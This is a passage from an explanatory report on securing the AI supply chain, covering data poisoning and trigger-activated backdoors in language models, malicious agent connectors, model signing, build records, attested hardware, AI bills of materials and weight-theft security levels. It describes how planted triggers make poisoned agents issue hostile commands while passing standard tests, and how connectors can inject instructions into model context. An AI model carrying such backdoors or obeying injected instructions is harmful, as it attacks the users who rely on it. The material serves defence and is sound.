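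A rare string of symbols was a much less effective trigger, at 10.5% for the largest agent. Filters that look for imitation chat transcripts would miss the most effective poisoned documents, which stated the false rule in ordinary prose.

The two studies probably disagree because one planted a general bias towards a company and the other planted a behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger. Instruction training gives a model a lot of practice in answering ordinary questions, which may well weaken a general bias. It contains no examples of the trigger, so it is unlikely to change what the model does when the trigger appears. This explanation is a guess, since neither team tested the behaviour the other planted. The amount of poisoned data also matters. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, 0.1% was about 100 million tokens, far more than in the 250-document study. Some of their attacks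 still succeeded at 0.0005%, or about 500,000 tokens.

A small fixed number of poisoned documents seems to be enough to plant a backdoor, but an attacker who wants to make a model worse in general needs to poison a larger share of the data. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) measured how a model's perplexity on clean text rises with the poisoned fraction ε. The relative increase roughly follows C·ε^a, where C and a vary with the model's size and the length of training. A few hundred poisoned documents among billions would therefore barely raise perplexity.

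The usual defence is to filter the data before training. Graf and colleagues suggest removing comments when extracting text, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post, and comparing copies of a page from different dates to see what strangers have added. Anthropic argues that poisoning is "somewhat defense-favored", because the attacker has to choose the documents first and the developer can then inspect both the data and the finished model. This argument applies less to the developer's customers, who usually cannot access the training data.

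### Tools that agents install or call

Each tool an agent uses is another dependency. The email assistant might reach the ticket system through a connector, a small program that translates the model's requests into commands the ticket system accepts. Companies install many connectors as ordinary packages, so these connectors carry the same risks as any other package.

Attackers already publish packages with names that someone building an agent might search for. OSV, a public database of security flaws and malicious packages, lists one called agent-framework-web in an April record, *MAL-2026-2725* (2026). OSV's *MAL-2026-3322* (2026), from May, describes another, microsoft-agents-auth-service, which searched for login keys and cloud credentials during installation and sent them to an outside address. Neither record includes the number of people who installed the package. A hurried developer,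 or a coding agent with permission to install packages, could easily mistake the second one for a login component for Microsoft's agents.

Connectors are riskier than most packages because they hold credentials for other systems and the model reads what they return. The ticket connector, for example, needs credentials to look up a ticket. A hostile connector can steal data directly or put instructions into the text it sends back. HiddenLayer warns of a similar problem with "skills", which are add-ons that extend what an agent can do. A skill may include written instructions for the model as well as code, and a scanner that looks for malicious code may miss harmful instructions written in English.

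Abandoned connectors are another problem. Suppose a contractor wrote and published the ticket connector, then stopped maintaining it. Nobody fixes its flaws, and anyone who takes over the contractor's publishing account can send an update to every user. If the connector relies on a website whose address has expired, someone else can register the address and answer the connector's requests. Carlini and colleagues have shown that the same method works on training data, as Graf and colleagues note. Public datasets are often lists of web addresses, and the researchers could buy expired ones and control what later users downloaded from them.

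Pinning protects against a hostile update to a connector that the company runs itself. It doesn't help when the connector runs on the supplier's server, because the supplier can change it at any time and the company has no copy to scan. The company should at least keep a list of connectors with a named person responsible for each, remove the ones nobody uses, and give the rest only the permissions they need.

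### A checkpoint for incoming components

Tan and colleagues propose handling most of these checks in one place, which they call a promotion gate. A package, dataset, adapter or model must pass through the gate, along with any evidence its supplier provides, before it can enter the systems where a company trains or runs its AI. The gate checks the format, verifies any signatures and records of origin, and scans the files. It can also use reports from an isolated test run, such as a report that the component unexpectedly tried to connect to the internet. It then allows the component, blocks it or quarantines it for a person to examine, and records the reasons.

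In one worked example, a team downloads a model from a public hub. The model is unsigned and its format can run code when loaded, so the gate quarantines it and lists what is missing. The publisher could repackage the model in a safer format or supply proof of its origin. If a test run showed the model starting unexpected programs, the gate could block it.

Tan and colleagues only propose the gate and report no experimental results. They plan to test it on an imitation of the PyTorch attack, a collection of malicious files from Hugging Face, and models with deliberate backdoors. They would measure coverage as the share of steps in an attack that trigger at least one rule. They also intend to count the harmless components the gate stops, which will matter just as much because a gate that quarantined everything would score very well on coverage.

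The gate would probably have stopped the fake Privacy Filter, which had no proof of origin and came with a script that ran outside commands. The agent-framework releases would have been harder to stop, because they came through Microsoft's own project on PyPI and might have passed any check of the publisher's identity, so the scan would have had to catch them. A model poisoned during pre-training could pass every check if its developer is honest, since the signature would be genuine, the format safe and the record of origin accurate.

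### Whether anyone can inspect a trained model

In these cases, the assumption that developers can inspect components held up fairly well for software once someone looked. Inspection often comes too late, but it gives definite answers. Three security companies caught the agent-framework stealer on the day it appeared, and they could identify the credentials it searched for, the files it installed, and how the second version differed from the first. The malicious torchtriton package went unnoticed for about five days, but PyTorch could then say exactly which files it copied.

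Nobody can yet do the same with weights. Hu and colleagues compared their poisoned models with clean ones on standard tests and found almost no difference (58.5% against 58.3% on average for the largest size after pre-training). The poisoned agents never issued the hostile command in response to ordinary requests for computer commands, and they did so in at most 0.06% of samples on another set of requests without the trigger. A customer who ran the same tests without knowing about the planted backdoor would have approved the model.

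Researchers have tried to detect backdoors more directly. The survey *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) sorts backdoor defences by when they act. Some remove suspicious samples before training, and others reduce their influence during it. A company that downloads a finished model can use only the methods that come after training. Some of these try to detect a poisoned model or input, and others retrain the model to behave normally. They need full access to the weights and a small set of clean data.

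These methods are worth trying on an important system that uses an open-weight model, because the company has the access they require. The company learns much less from finding no backdoor than from finding one, because the attacker chose the trigger and the behaviour and may have chosen something the methods weren't built to find. No current method can certify that a set of weights has no hidden behaviour.

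Companies arguably don't need certainty that a component is safe. They already use plenty of software that nobody has fully inspected, and they manage the risk by buying from reputable suppliers and testing what they buy. The cases so far partly support this view. The attackers who targeted PyTorch, Agent Framework and Hugging Face users all relied on ordinary malicious code, while researchers created the backdoors in the poisoning studies. A company with limited time should probably secure its packages and scripts first.

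Both parts of the reply have gaps, though. A reputable supplier is less likely to plant a backdoor or let someone tamper with the files, but it may train on the same public web as everyone else. Testing works best when it resembles the system's real use. Hu and colleagues' most successful trigger was a kind of file path normally found on one company's machines, so that company might discover the backdoor by trying the agent on its own computers. A tester elsewhere would probably never see it. If the trigger is instead a rare string of symbols, nobody is likely to type it by chance.

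Tan and colleagues recommend tight limits on permissions, files and network connections, which also reduce what a hidden behaviour could do. An agent that can't download and run programs can't carry out the command that Hu and colleagues planted, even if its weights contain the hidden behaviour.

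## Signatures, build records and bills of materials for models

Nobody can certify a model by inspecting its weights, so companies depend on evidence about where it came from. Software developers already produce this kind of evidence by signing their releases, keeping records of how they built them, and publishing lists of the components inside. AI developers have started to do the same for models, with mixed success.

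### Integrity, provenance and trustworthiness

A model has integrity if its files are exactly the ones somebody released. Its provenance is a checkable record of who made it, from what, and how. It is trustworthy if it behaves as its users need, even when an attacker chooses the input.

A model can have integrity without provenance. Everyone who downloaded the fake Privacy Filter from Hugging Face received exactly the files the attacker had uploaded, and the attacker could have signed them. A model with both integrity and provenance can still be untrustworthy. For example, a laboratory might publish a complete and accurate account of a training run without knowing that the web data included 250 poisoned documents.

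*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group that includes Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, sorts signed claims about models into three kinds. An integrity claim ties a model to a digest, a short code computed from its files. A provenance claim describes the process and inputs that produced it. A property claim covers anything else, such as a benchmark score. Every claim ends with "as attested by identity A", and the user has to decide whether to trust A before checking anything else. If A turns out to have lied, the user can stop trusting A. Signing therefore lets people hold someone responsible for a claim, but the claim may still be false.

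### Signing a model with three files

Signing starts with a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short code. SHA-256, a common one, always produces 64 characters, and a tiny change to the file gives a completely different result. The hash of the word "hello" begins with 2cf24dba, while that of "Hello" begins with 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to construct two different files with the same SHA-256 hash.

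Suppose the open-weight model behind the email assistant consists of three files: the weights, a settings file, and a tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) describes a process that would apply to this model as follows:

1. The publisher's signing tool computes a hash of each of the three files.
2. It writes a manifest, which lists each file's name next to its hash.
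3. It signs the manifest with a private key that only the publisher has. The signature goes into a separate file, so the model itself stays the same.
4. If the publisher uses the Sigstore service, the tool also records the signature in a public log.
5. The company downloads the model and the signature. Its own tool checks that the signature matches the manifest and the publisher's identity, computes the three hashes again, and compares them with the manifest.

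Now suppose that someone breaks into the hub and changes one byte of the weights. The company's tool would find something like this (the hashes are invented, and shortened to eight characters):

| File | Hash in the signed manifest | Hash of the downloaded file | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 9c41e7b2 | 51d80fa6 | Different |
| Settings | 07be3d95 | 07be3d95 | Same |
| Tokenizer | e2f86a10 | e2f86a10 | Same |

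The tool rejects the whole model if it finds a single mismatch, even though it can't distinguish a disk error from an attack. In its demonstration, Red Hat signed IBM's Granite 3.2 model, deleted the settings file and ran the check again, which failed with a "signature mismatch" error.

The attacker could edit the manifest to contain the new hash, but then the publisher's signature would no longer match the manifest. They could also write a new manifest and sign it themselves. That signature would be valid but carry the wrong name, and a company that checks only for a valid signature would accept it. The company must therefore tell its tool whose signature to accept. IBM's *Signature verification* page, for example, gives the exact email address that should appear on a Granite signature.

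One signature on the manifest covers the whole set of files. Signing each file separately would be simpler, but Red Hat points out that this would let an attacker or a careless user combine signed files that don't belong together. Hashing the files individually saves time with large models, because a computer can hash several at once and a user who needs only some of the files can check just those.

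A signature covers only the files in the manifest, and publishers sometimes leave files out. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (August 2026) describes an attack through the templates around a model, which determine how a program arranges the user's text before the model receives it. The paper finds that people often add or edit templates after signing the weights, so the signature doesn't protect the templates. Signing the whole release and verifying it when the model runs would stop this attack, but publishers on open hubs rarely do so.

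### Sigstore and the problem of keys

Traditionally, a publisher has to keep its private key secret for years, because anyone who steals it can sign malicious files in the publisher's name. The Coalition for Secure AI illustrates this risk with the SolarWinds incident, in which attackers compromised a widely used network-management product.

Sigstore, a free public service, lets publishers sign models without long-lived keys. The publisher logs in through an existing account, such as Google or GitHub. Sigstore then issues a certificate that links a new key to that account and expires soon after the publisher signs the model. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains that users can still verify the signature after the certificate expires, because a public log contains proof of the signing.

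A thief now has to take over the publisher's account instead of stealing a key. Sigstore's log makes signatures public but doesn't prevent anyone from signing, so the company has to watch it for signatures that it didn't make. Sigstore nonetheless presents the log as a way to prevent a rogue insider from releasing models in the company's name. These protections also assume that the cryptography is sound.

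### From a proposal to the model hubs

In October 2023, Google (2023) proposed using Sigstore for models. In April 2025, an OpenSSF working group released version 1.0 of a model-signing library that works with Sigstore and with traditional keys and certificates. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) describes the library as suitable for models of any format and size.

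In June the group turned the library's signature format into a specification, OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), so that other tools could produce and check the same signatures. A single OMS signature can cover datasets as well as weights, settings and tokenizers, according to *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025).

The Coalition for Secure AI recommended OMS in September 2025 and set out three levels of maturity. At the first, publishers sign their files. At the second, they also link signatures together, so a company's signature on its fine-tuned email assistant would refer back to the signature on the original model. The third adds structured claims about how the model was developed, which a company's software can check automatically against the company's rules. For example, the software might reject any model whose claims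 don't name a training dataset.

NVIDIA was the first large hub to adopt signing. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025 and marks them with a "Signed" badge. These include Meta's Llama 3.1. Users check the signature with NVIDIA's certificate, so they still have to trust that NVIDIA received the right files from Meta.

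OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes an experiment in which Kaggle, Google's hub, automatically signed each model during upload, using the uploader's identity. This requires no extra work from publishers, which probably matters more for adoption than any technical feature. But someone who broke into a publisher's Kaggle account would also get valid signatures.

Adoption elsewhere is limited. IBM signs its Granite models but calls the feature experimental. Signing is harder to adopt on Hugging Face, where the email assistant's model came from, than on NGC. Many unrelated people publish on Hugging Face, and many of its popular models are copies that someone other than the developer has converted.

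Signatures are also useless if nobody checks them. Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* presents a tool for Kubernetes, a system that many companies use to run programs on clusters of computers. Before a program that uses a model can start, the tool verifies the model and blocks the program if the check fails. The tool is an early version and checks only programs that someone has labelled for checking.

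### Build records for training runs

A signature on a finished model does not show how the publisher made it. Developers of ordinary software use build records for this, and the main standard for them is SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), which Google released in 2021 and later gave to OpenSSF. SLSA's *Build* track has three levels above zero, and the company could apply them to the job that fine-tunes its email assistant.

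At level 1, the training system automatically records who ran the job, by what process, and with which main inputs, here the base model and the support tickets. This record helps engineers find mistakes, but anyone can forge it. At level 2, a hosted service runs the job and signs the record itself, so any tampering after the job finishes can be detected. At level 3, the service also prevents jobs from influencing one another and prevents the code they run from reaching the signing key. A malicious package like the Agent Framework stealer could then search the training job for credentials without finding that key.

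Even a level 3 record protects only the job. If someone alters the training script beforehand, the service will record that it ran the altered script, and the company will notice the change only if it compares that version with the one its engineers approved. Version 1.2 of SLSA has a separate track for protecting source code.

Large training runs are harder to bring up to level 3. Google's white paper *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain* explains that training takes a long time, uses a lot of computing power, and is difficult to isolate from other systems. The software that writes the record has to run where the person who started the job can't control it, so developers need shared training services that work with AI chips. Existing build services for ordinary software usually don't support these chips.

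Google has started by signing a record that links each of its models to the account that trained it, so that an insider can't replace the weights unnoticed. It is also considering searching its existing storage logs to learn which data a training run used. These logs cover every file that a job opened, but it is often hard to tell from them which dataset or model a file belonged to.

A long training run also produces many checkpoints. If an attacker corrupts one and the run later crashes, it may resume from the corrupted copy. Google recommends signing every checkpoint if other people share the cluster. Its signing library doesn't do this by default because checkpoints can be huge and signing them slows training.

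How much detail a data record should contain is still an open question. A record could simply name the dataset, or it could include a code for every document in it, which would let an investigator check whether the model had trained on a particular page. The second option takes far more storage and effort. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) notes that developers also lack an efficient way to tie a signed statement about training data cryptographically to the resulting model.

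### Can an outsider rebuild a model?

Relying on a build record means trusting whoever operates the build service. That trust is unnecessary if outsiders can check a build by repeating it, which is the second assumption behind secure development guidance. The assumption holds well for ordinary software. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) cites figures showing that more than 96% of the packages in one version of Debian, a free operating system, come out identical when testers build them twice under deliberately different conditions.

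Large training runs usually fail this test. The result depends on the training code, the data and its order, the random numbers used, the versions of dozens of programs, and the hardware. Hatta (2026), in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*, observes that even if a developer published all 17 components on a widely used openness checklist, outsiders might still not get the same weights.

Much of the trouble comes from rounding. Computers store most numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition can change the answer. For example, suppose a machine keeps only three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds 100.4 to 100, then does the same again and ends with 100. If it starts with 0.4 + 0.4, it gets 0.8, then rounds 100.8 to 101. An AI chip divides each long sum among thousands of small processors, and different chips divide it differently.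 The resulting differences are tiny at first, but they accumulate because each training step starts from the weights the last one produced.

Most machine-learning software has a "deterministic" mode that gives the same result every time on the same machine. An outsider probably has different hardware, so this mode doesn't help much with verification.

Some engineers think people exaggerate the difficulty of reproducing a model. Hatta cites the US Software Engineering Institute, which argues that careful control of random numbers and parallel processing removes most of the difficulty, and a research team that reproduced seven deep-learning models exactly. The obstacles do seem to be engineering problems rather than fundamental limits. But even with perfect repeatability, checking a large language model would mean paying for the whole training run again.

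The company Gensyn tried to solve both problems with Open-1B, a language model with 1.6 billion weights. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team fixed the order of every sum, the order of the training data and the source of random numbers, so that ordinary processors, NVIDIA chips and Apple chips all give identical results. The team published the data, the code, a checkpoint for every 100 steps and a hash for each step. Anyone with a suitable computer can repeat a single training step and compare the result's hash with the published one. Many volunteers can share this work, so nobody has to repeat the whole run.

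Training Open-1B took Gensyn 29.5 days on six machines with 48 chips in all, about five times as long as it would have taken with standard software. The slowdown limited Gensyn to about a tenth of the training data used for OLMo 2 1B, a comparable open model, and Open-1B scores lower on benchmarks. A leading laboratory is unlikely to accept a fivefold slowdown on its largest runs.

Volunteers would also have to check nearly all the training steps. Open-1B trained on roughly 400 billion tokens at about 4.7 million per step, or around 85,000 steps. If volunteers check half of them, a single falsified step has an even chance of escaping detection. The 250 poisoned documents used by Souly and colleagues, about 420,000 tokens in total, would easily fit into one step. It is uncertain whether a backdoor planted in one step would survive the rest of training, since that team scattered its documents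 through the data.

A complete audit would establish that Gensyn used only the data it published. This would rule out secret additions, but the published data could still be poisoned. Knowing exactly which documents a model was trained on doesn't tell an auditor what the model learned from them, so Donaghy and colleagues go too far when they write that an auditor can be certain which biases the model may have.

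### Quantized copies

The company may not even be running the file that the developer signed. Many people use quantized models, which store each weight with less precision, for example in 4 bits instead of 16, so that the model fits on cheaper hardware. A third party often makes the quantized copy, and the developer's signature doesn't apply to it because the weights have changed. The third party can sign the copy, but Liu and Tsai point out that a dishonest one could just as easily sign a copy with a backdoor.

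Quantizing a model takes far less computing power than training it, so an outsider could reasonably repeat this step and compare the files. Liu and Tsai examined the 200 most-downloaded collections of quantized models in GGUF, a common format, on Hugging Face in August 2026. Two contained no model weights. None of the other 198 recorded enough information to repeat the procedure, although the original weights and any calibration data seemed to be available for up to 148 of them.

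They then tried to reproduce eight files from four collections with unusually good documentation. The published information was enough to reproduce only one. With two more details, they could reproduce seven on ordinary PC processors: a list of the precision used for each part of the model, and a compiler setting that determines whether the computer rounds once or twice when it multiplies two numbers and adds a third. Neither detail is hard to publish. Turning the setting off made the results agree across the two types of processor in the main test, and the model's perplexity rose by only 0.06%.

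Requiring a copy to match the rebuilt one exactly is much safer than accepting a near match. Liu and Tsai found that random tampering with up to about 0.2% of the weights could pass as honest rounding differences, and that a carefully targeted change escaped their statistical test. Even an exact match wouldn't help if the original publisher had designed the full-precision weights to misbehave once quantized, because an honest rebuild would reproduce the same bad behaviour.

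The second assumption therefore does not hold for most large training runs, at least at a price developers will pay. It could hold fairly soon for quantization if publishers recorded a little more information.

### Attested hardware

If outsiders can't repeat a training run, they might instead rely on the hardware for a record of what happened. A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor that even the machine's owner can't access. Before anyone sends it work, the hardware produces a signed statement of the software it has loaded, a process called attestation. Outsiders can trace the signature back to the chip's manufacturer.

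Confidential computing began on ordinary processors and now extends to AI chips. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how the processor and the NVIDIA chip each supply a report, and the NVIDIA chip releases its encryption keys only after both reports pass a check. Data and weights are protected both inside the chips and as they move between them.

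*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) outlines how this could provide evidence about training. In a system from EQTY, keys stored in the hardware sign a record of the software the machine loaded at startup, and another key signs the code and data it loads later. An auditor with the full logs can check them against the signatures. The company behind the email assistant could ask its cloud provider for such a record of the fine-tuning job, which would be strong evidence that nobody had swapped the script.

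The auditor now has to trust both the manufacturer and the cloud provider. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that the provider has to protect the machines from physical attack. That is a weak point if the provider, or a developer with its own data centre, is under suspicion. NVIDIA didn't claim that its system could resist sophisticated physical tampering, according to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*.

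Speed is less of an obstacle than it used to be. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* cites a slowdown of under 7% for running a Llama model with 8 billion weights on protected hardware, and almost none for one with 70 billion. Those figures do not cover training, which is more demanding, and many clusters contain older chips without the necessary protection. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) describes training a large model entirely inside the protected part of an ordinary processor as often impractical. It proposes letting fast, unprotected chips do most of the calculation while the protected processor repeats a random sample of it. Coordinating attestation across many machines is also difficult. *Atlas* (2025), a design that combines attested hardware with signed records for models, leaves distributed training for future work.

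### Bills of materials for AI

A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists a product's components so that a company can quickly find out whether a newly discovered flaw affects the product. An AI BOM adds the model and its data. For the email assistant, it might list the base model and its hash, the quantized version, the adapter, the support tickets used for fine-tuning, the connectors, and the ordinary software packages. If researchers reported a backdoor in the base model, the company could search its AI BOMs for every system that used that model.

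The two main formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, are both machine-readable. SPDX is an international standard that many industries already use for SBOMs, and its newer versions have separate sections for AI models and datasets. OWASP's CycloneDX has a variant called ML-BOM that can include a model card, the descriptive page that publishers usually attach to a model. A company that buys from many suppliers will probably need tools that can handle both formats.

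Governments have been moving towards AI BOMs for several years. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026) quotes a 2023 CISA statement that SBOMs should cover AI models and their dependencies, including data. The G7 countries' cybersecurity agencies published a shared vision in June 2025. *A shared G7 Vision on Software Bill of Materials for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from Germany's cybersecurity agency, BSI, presents it as a concept to develop further.

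The more detailed document followed on 12 May 2026. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) calls it the group's first guidance on the subject and presents its minimum elements as recommendations. Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Cyber Agencies Issue New SBOMs for AI Guidance* reports that the elements fall into seven clusters. Some elements, such as component names, hashes, licences and dependencies, also appear in ordinary SBOMs. The law firm Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) lists new ones, such as the model's ancestry and training, the origin and sensitivity of its datasets, and its protection against adversarial inputs and prompt injection.

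These elements supplement an ordinary SBOM and don't replace it. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on minimum elements for a software bill of materials* (2026) announces a separate update to the general 2021 rules, and the new version explicitly covers AI software. In *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), the French agency ANSSI says it expects the AI guidance to change as the technology develops.

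In its white paper, Google questioned whether AI needs its own bill of materials. It argued that an SLSA record can already contain the same supply chain information and that a model card usually contains the rest, though it said its view might change. This seems right for a single well-documented model, but a company with hundreds of suppliers would find it easier to search lists in one format than to read hundreds of model cards.

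A more serious problem is that the lists may be inaccurate. A tool can compile much of an ordinary SBOM automatically, but it can't extract a list of training datasets from the weights, so the buyer depends on what the developer chooses to disclose. Tan and colleagues add that developers rarely tie their claims about data, code and build environment cryptographically to the model. A bill of materials could therefore describe an earlier version of the model or a different model.

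Current documentation is too sparse to inspire much confidence. Liu and Tsai searched the model cards of their 198 collections and found that only 19 named the release of the software that had quantized the model. Eighteen of those came from two publishers who used standard templates. None named the compiler or the type of processor. Sixty mentioned hardware, but only for running the model. Publishers can record all these details automatically. Details of the training data are harder to gather and sometimes embarrassing to publish, so there is little reason to expect that publishers document them better.

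### Four attacks and three controls

The controls overlap, but they detect different things. The table assumes that the company actually carries out the checks.

| Attack | Signature on the model | Signed build record | AI BOM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone swaps a file after release | Detects it | Detects it if the record contains the file's hash | Detects it only if the list contains the hash and is itself authentic |
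| A thief signs a malicious model with a stolen key | Doesn't detect it, though an unexpected entry in a public log may expose it | Detects it if the company also requires a record from a build service that the thief can't control | Doesn't detect it, because the thief can write a matching list |
| Someone alters the training script | Doesn't detect it, because the publisher signs the result as usual | Detects it if the company compares the recorded script with the approved one | Doesn't normally detect it |
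| Someone poisons the training data | Doesn't detect it | Doesn't detect it, but may identify the dataset afterwards | Doesn't detect it, but may identify the dataset afterwards |

The most important objection to this work, shown in the bottom row, is that a correctly signed and documented model can still be poisoned. A careless buyer may trust the model more because of its "Signed" badge. Google (2025) acknowledges part of the problem when it says signing lets users trust a model "assuming the training infrastructure is trustworthy and not compromised", but poisoned data can enter training even when the infrastructure is sound.

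Defenders of signing reply that it was never meant to prove that a model behaves well. The Coalition for Secure AI states that signing doesn't guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness, and tells publishers to combine it with rigorous testing. If a model with a valid signature misbehaves, investigators can rule out tampering at the hub or during download and concentrate on the developer. If someone later discovers that a dataset was poisoned, investigators can use signed records to find the models trained on it and any models built from those.

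This works well once someone discovers a problem, but standard tests failed to distinguish Hu and colleagues' poisoned models from clean ones. It also depends on records that identify datasets precisely, which most publishers don't yet provide. Signing the datasets themselves would help earlier in one common case, when an attacker buys an expired web address and changes the images or text behind it. A developer with signed hashes of the original files would notice the change before training.

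The company can benefit from signed records without waiting for its suppliers, because it controls its own fine-tuning. For example, it might discover that a customer planted instructions in a batch of support tickets in March. With a dated, signed record of the tickets used in each fine-tuning run, it can find the versions of the email assistant trained on that batch and go back to the last one that wasn't.

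## Protecting model weights and the development environment

A signature reveals changes to a model's files, but it can't prevent or detect copying, which leaves the files unchanged. To keep a model private, its developer has to control who can access the weights and how data can leave the machines that hold them.

### Why weights are an unusual asset

The weights hold most of the value of a training run. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the US research organisation RAND (2024), cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Reproducing such a model would also require the data and the engineers' methods, but a thief with the weights needs only hardware to run them and knowledge of the model's architecture (how its parts fit together), which the weights may reveal. RAND put the cost of running such a model at under half a cent per thousand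 tokens.

A company can't keep the weights only in isolated storage, because it has to load them on many internet-connected servers to answer its customers. Researchers need them for fine-tuning and other experiments, staff use the model internally, and some customers run it on their own machines. Each copy gives attackers another copy to steal. According to *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, weights are sometimes still stored on researchers' laptops.

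A developer has no way to disable stolen model weights on someone else's computer, whereas it can make a stolen password useless by changing it. The thief can also run the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing press reports on models from Meta and Mistral.

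The largest models are harder to steal because they take up terabytes, so copying one takes time and the transfer is easier to notice. Most people who work with a model also only need to send it inputs, not read the file. Size gives less protection to the company with the email assistant, because its base model is public. If the company fine-tuned that model by training an adapter, the only secret part may fit on a memory stick.

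### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government. It compiled 38 methods of stealing weights, ranging from exploiting unpatched software and offering bribes to seizing the building by military force, and asked the experts how feasible each one was for five classes of attacker. It then defined five security levels, each based on the class of attacker that a system should withstand. Each level includes all the controls of the levels below it.

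| Level | Attacker | Main controls added |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Restrict and log access, encrypt weights where possible, require more than a password to log in |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Keep weights only on servers, track every copy, protect encryption keys in a dedicated system, hire outside testers |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, and insiders such as disgruntled employees | Let staff use weights only through an interface that makes copying hard, require several people to approve sensitive access, search the premises for hidden devices |
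| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies | Isolate the storage, use hardware to limit how fast data can leave, use confidential computing, ban unauthorized devices |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Store weights on a completely isolated network, supervise everyone who has access, accept hardware and software only from extremely reliable sources |

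The scheme also includes ordinary software security practices. RAND expects developers to follow NIST's Secure Software Development Framework from SL2 onwards, and calls for SLSA level 3 build records for all software at SL4. SL2 does not cover insider threats, although RAND considers insiders one of the biggest risks to a system at that level.

Because model weights are so large, limiting outgoing data can make them slow to steal. If a model takes up one terabyte and the hardware lets only 100 kilobytes a second leave the machines, a thief would need nearly four months to get the whole model out, while the service could still send roughly 25,000 tokens of text a second. A service with many millions of users sends far more text, so it would need a looser limit or many separate ones, which a thief could use in parallel. RAND's experts argued heatedly over this control. Some considered it extremely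 useful and cheap, while others thought it would fail to stop thieves and would seriously harm legitimate use.

RAND also asks for two independent layers of protection at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. Any single layer may fail because capable attackers often have zero-days, flaws that the software's vendor doesn't yet know about. If an attacker had a one-in-ten chance of getting through each independent layer, two layers would cut the chance of getting through them all to one in 100, and four would cut it to one in 10,000. This calculation doesn't apply if the same stolen administrator account opens every layer.

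The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 and disagreed more as the levels rose. Their views ranged from thinking the SL3 controls were enough against any attacker to claiming that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights, with some insisting on a few dozen at most. RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and that reaching it would probably take help from national security agencies.

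These levels are therefore best read as informed estimates. RAND does not present them as a complete standard or a compliance regime, and no experiment has shown that a company with every SL3 control would stop a criminal syndicate.

### The companies' own commitments

In 2024, RAND observed that AI companies' voluntary safety frameworks promised security in proportion to each model's danger but lacked concrete plans for providing it. The companies have since described their security goals somewhat more specifically. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it announced that it had adopted a stricter security standard, ASL-3, intended mainly to stop sophisticated non-state attackers. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework recommended security levels based on RAND's for models with particular dangerous abilities.

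OpenAI made a broader statement in October 2026, which Daily Pakistan's *Saudi Engineer faces up to 5 Years in Jail* prints in full. OpenAI said its security programme is designed to protect against threats "from insider risks to cybercriminals to nation states". On RAND's scale, that could mean anything from SL3 to SL5, depending on which nation-state operations OpenAI means. The statement also leaves open how often the programme would succeed.

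The level of security matters more as models become capable of doing more harm if stolen. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help. It also reaches the threshold if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal. In a preliminary assessment of Astra, OpenAI could not rule out that the model had reached this threshold.

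Outsiders can confirm very little of this. The speaker in *Security* notes that the laboratories' actual RAND security levels aren't public and offers only a personal estimate. Companies have a good reason to withhold details of their defences, which would help an attacker. But they could let an outside team with full access test the defences, then publish the level it confirmed and the main exceptions. RAND's SL3 controls already include an elite outside team with access to the system's design, so publishing the result would be a fairly small addition.

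### Copying, distillation and ordinary use

Someone can also obtain much of a model's ability without access to its weights through distillation, which means training a less capable model on the answers of a more capable one. For example, a developer might send a leading model a million programming problems, save the solutions, and train its own model to produce similar ones. The imitation has different weights and is usually strongest on the kinds of task the developer asked about.

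Distillation is also a normal technique. Companies use it to make smaller and cheaper versions of their own models, and CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* notes that companies and open-source groups commonly distil other systems in legitimate work. What separates this from abuse is mostly permission and the methods used to get the answers:

| | What the person obtains | Does it need a break-in? | How the provider might notice |
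|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the weights | The model itself | Yes, or a dishonest insider | Unusual access to files, or a large transfer |
| Distillation | Training data for an imitation | No, ordinary access is enough | Large numbers of similar or systematic requests |
| Ordinary use | Answers to the user's own questions | No | Nothing unusual to notice |

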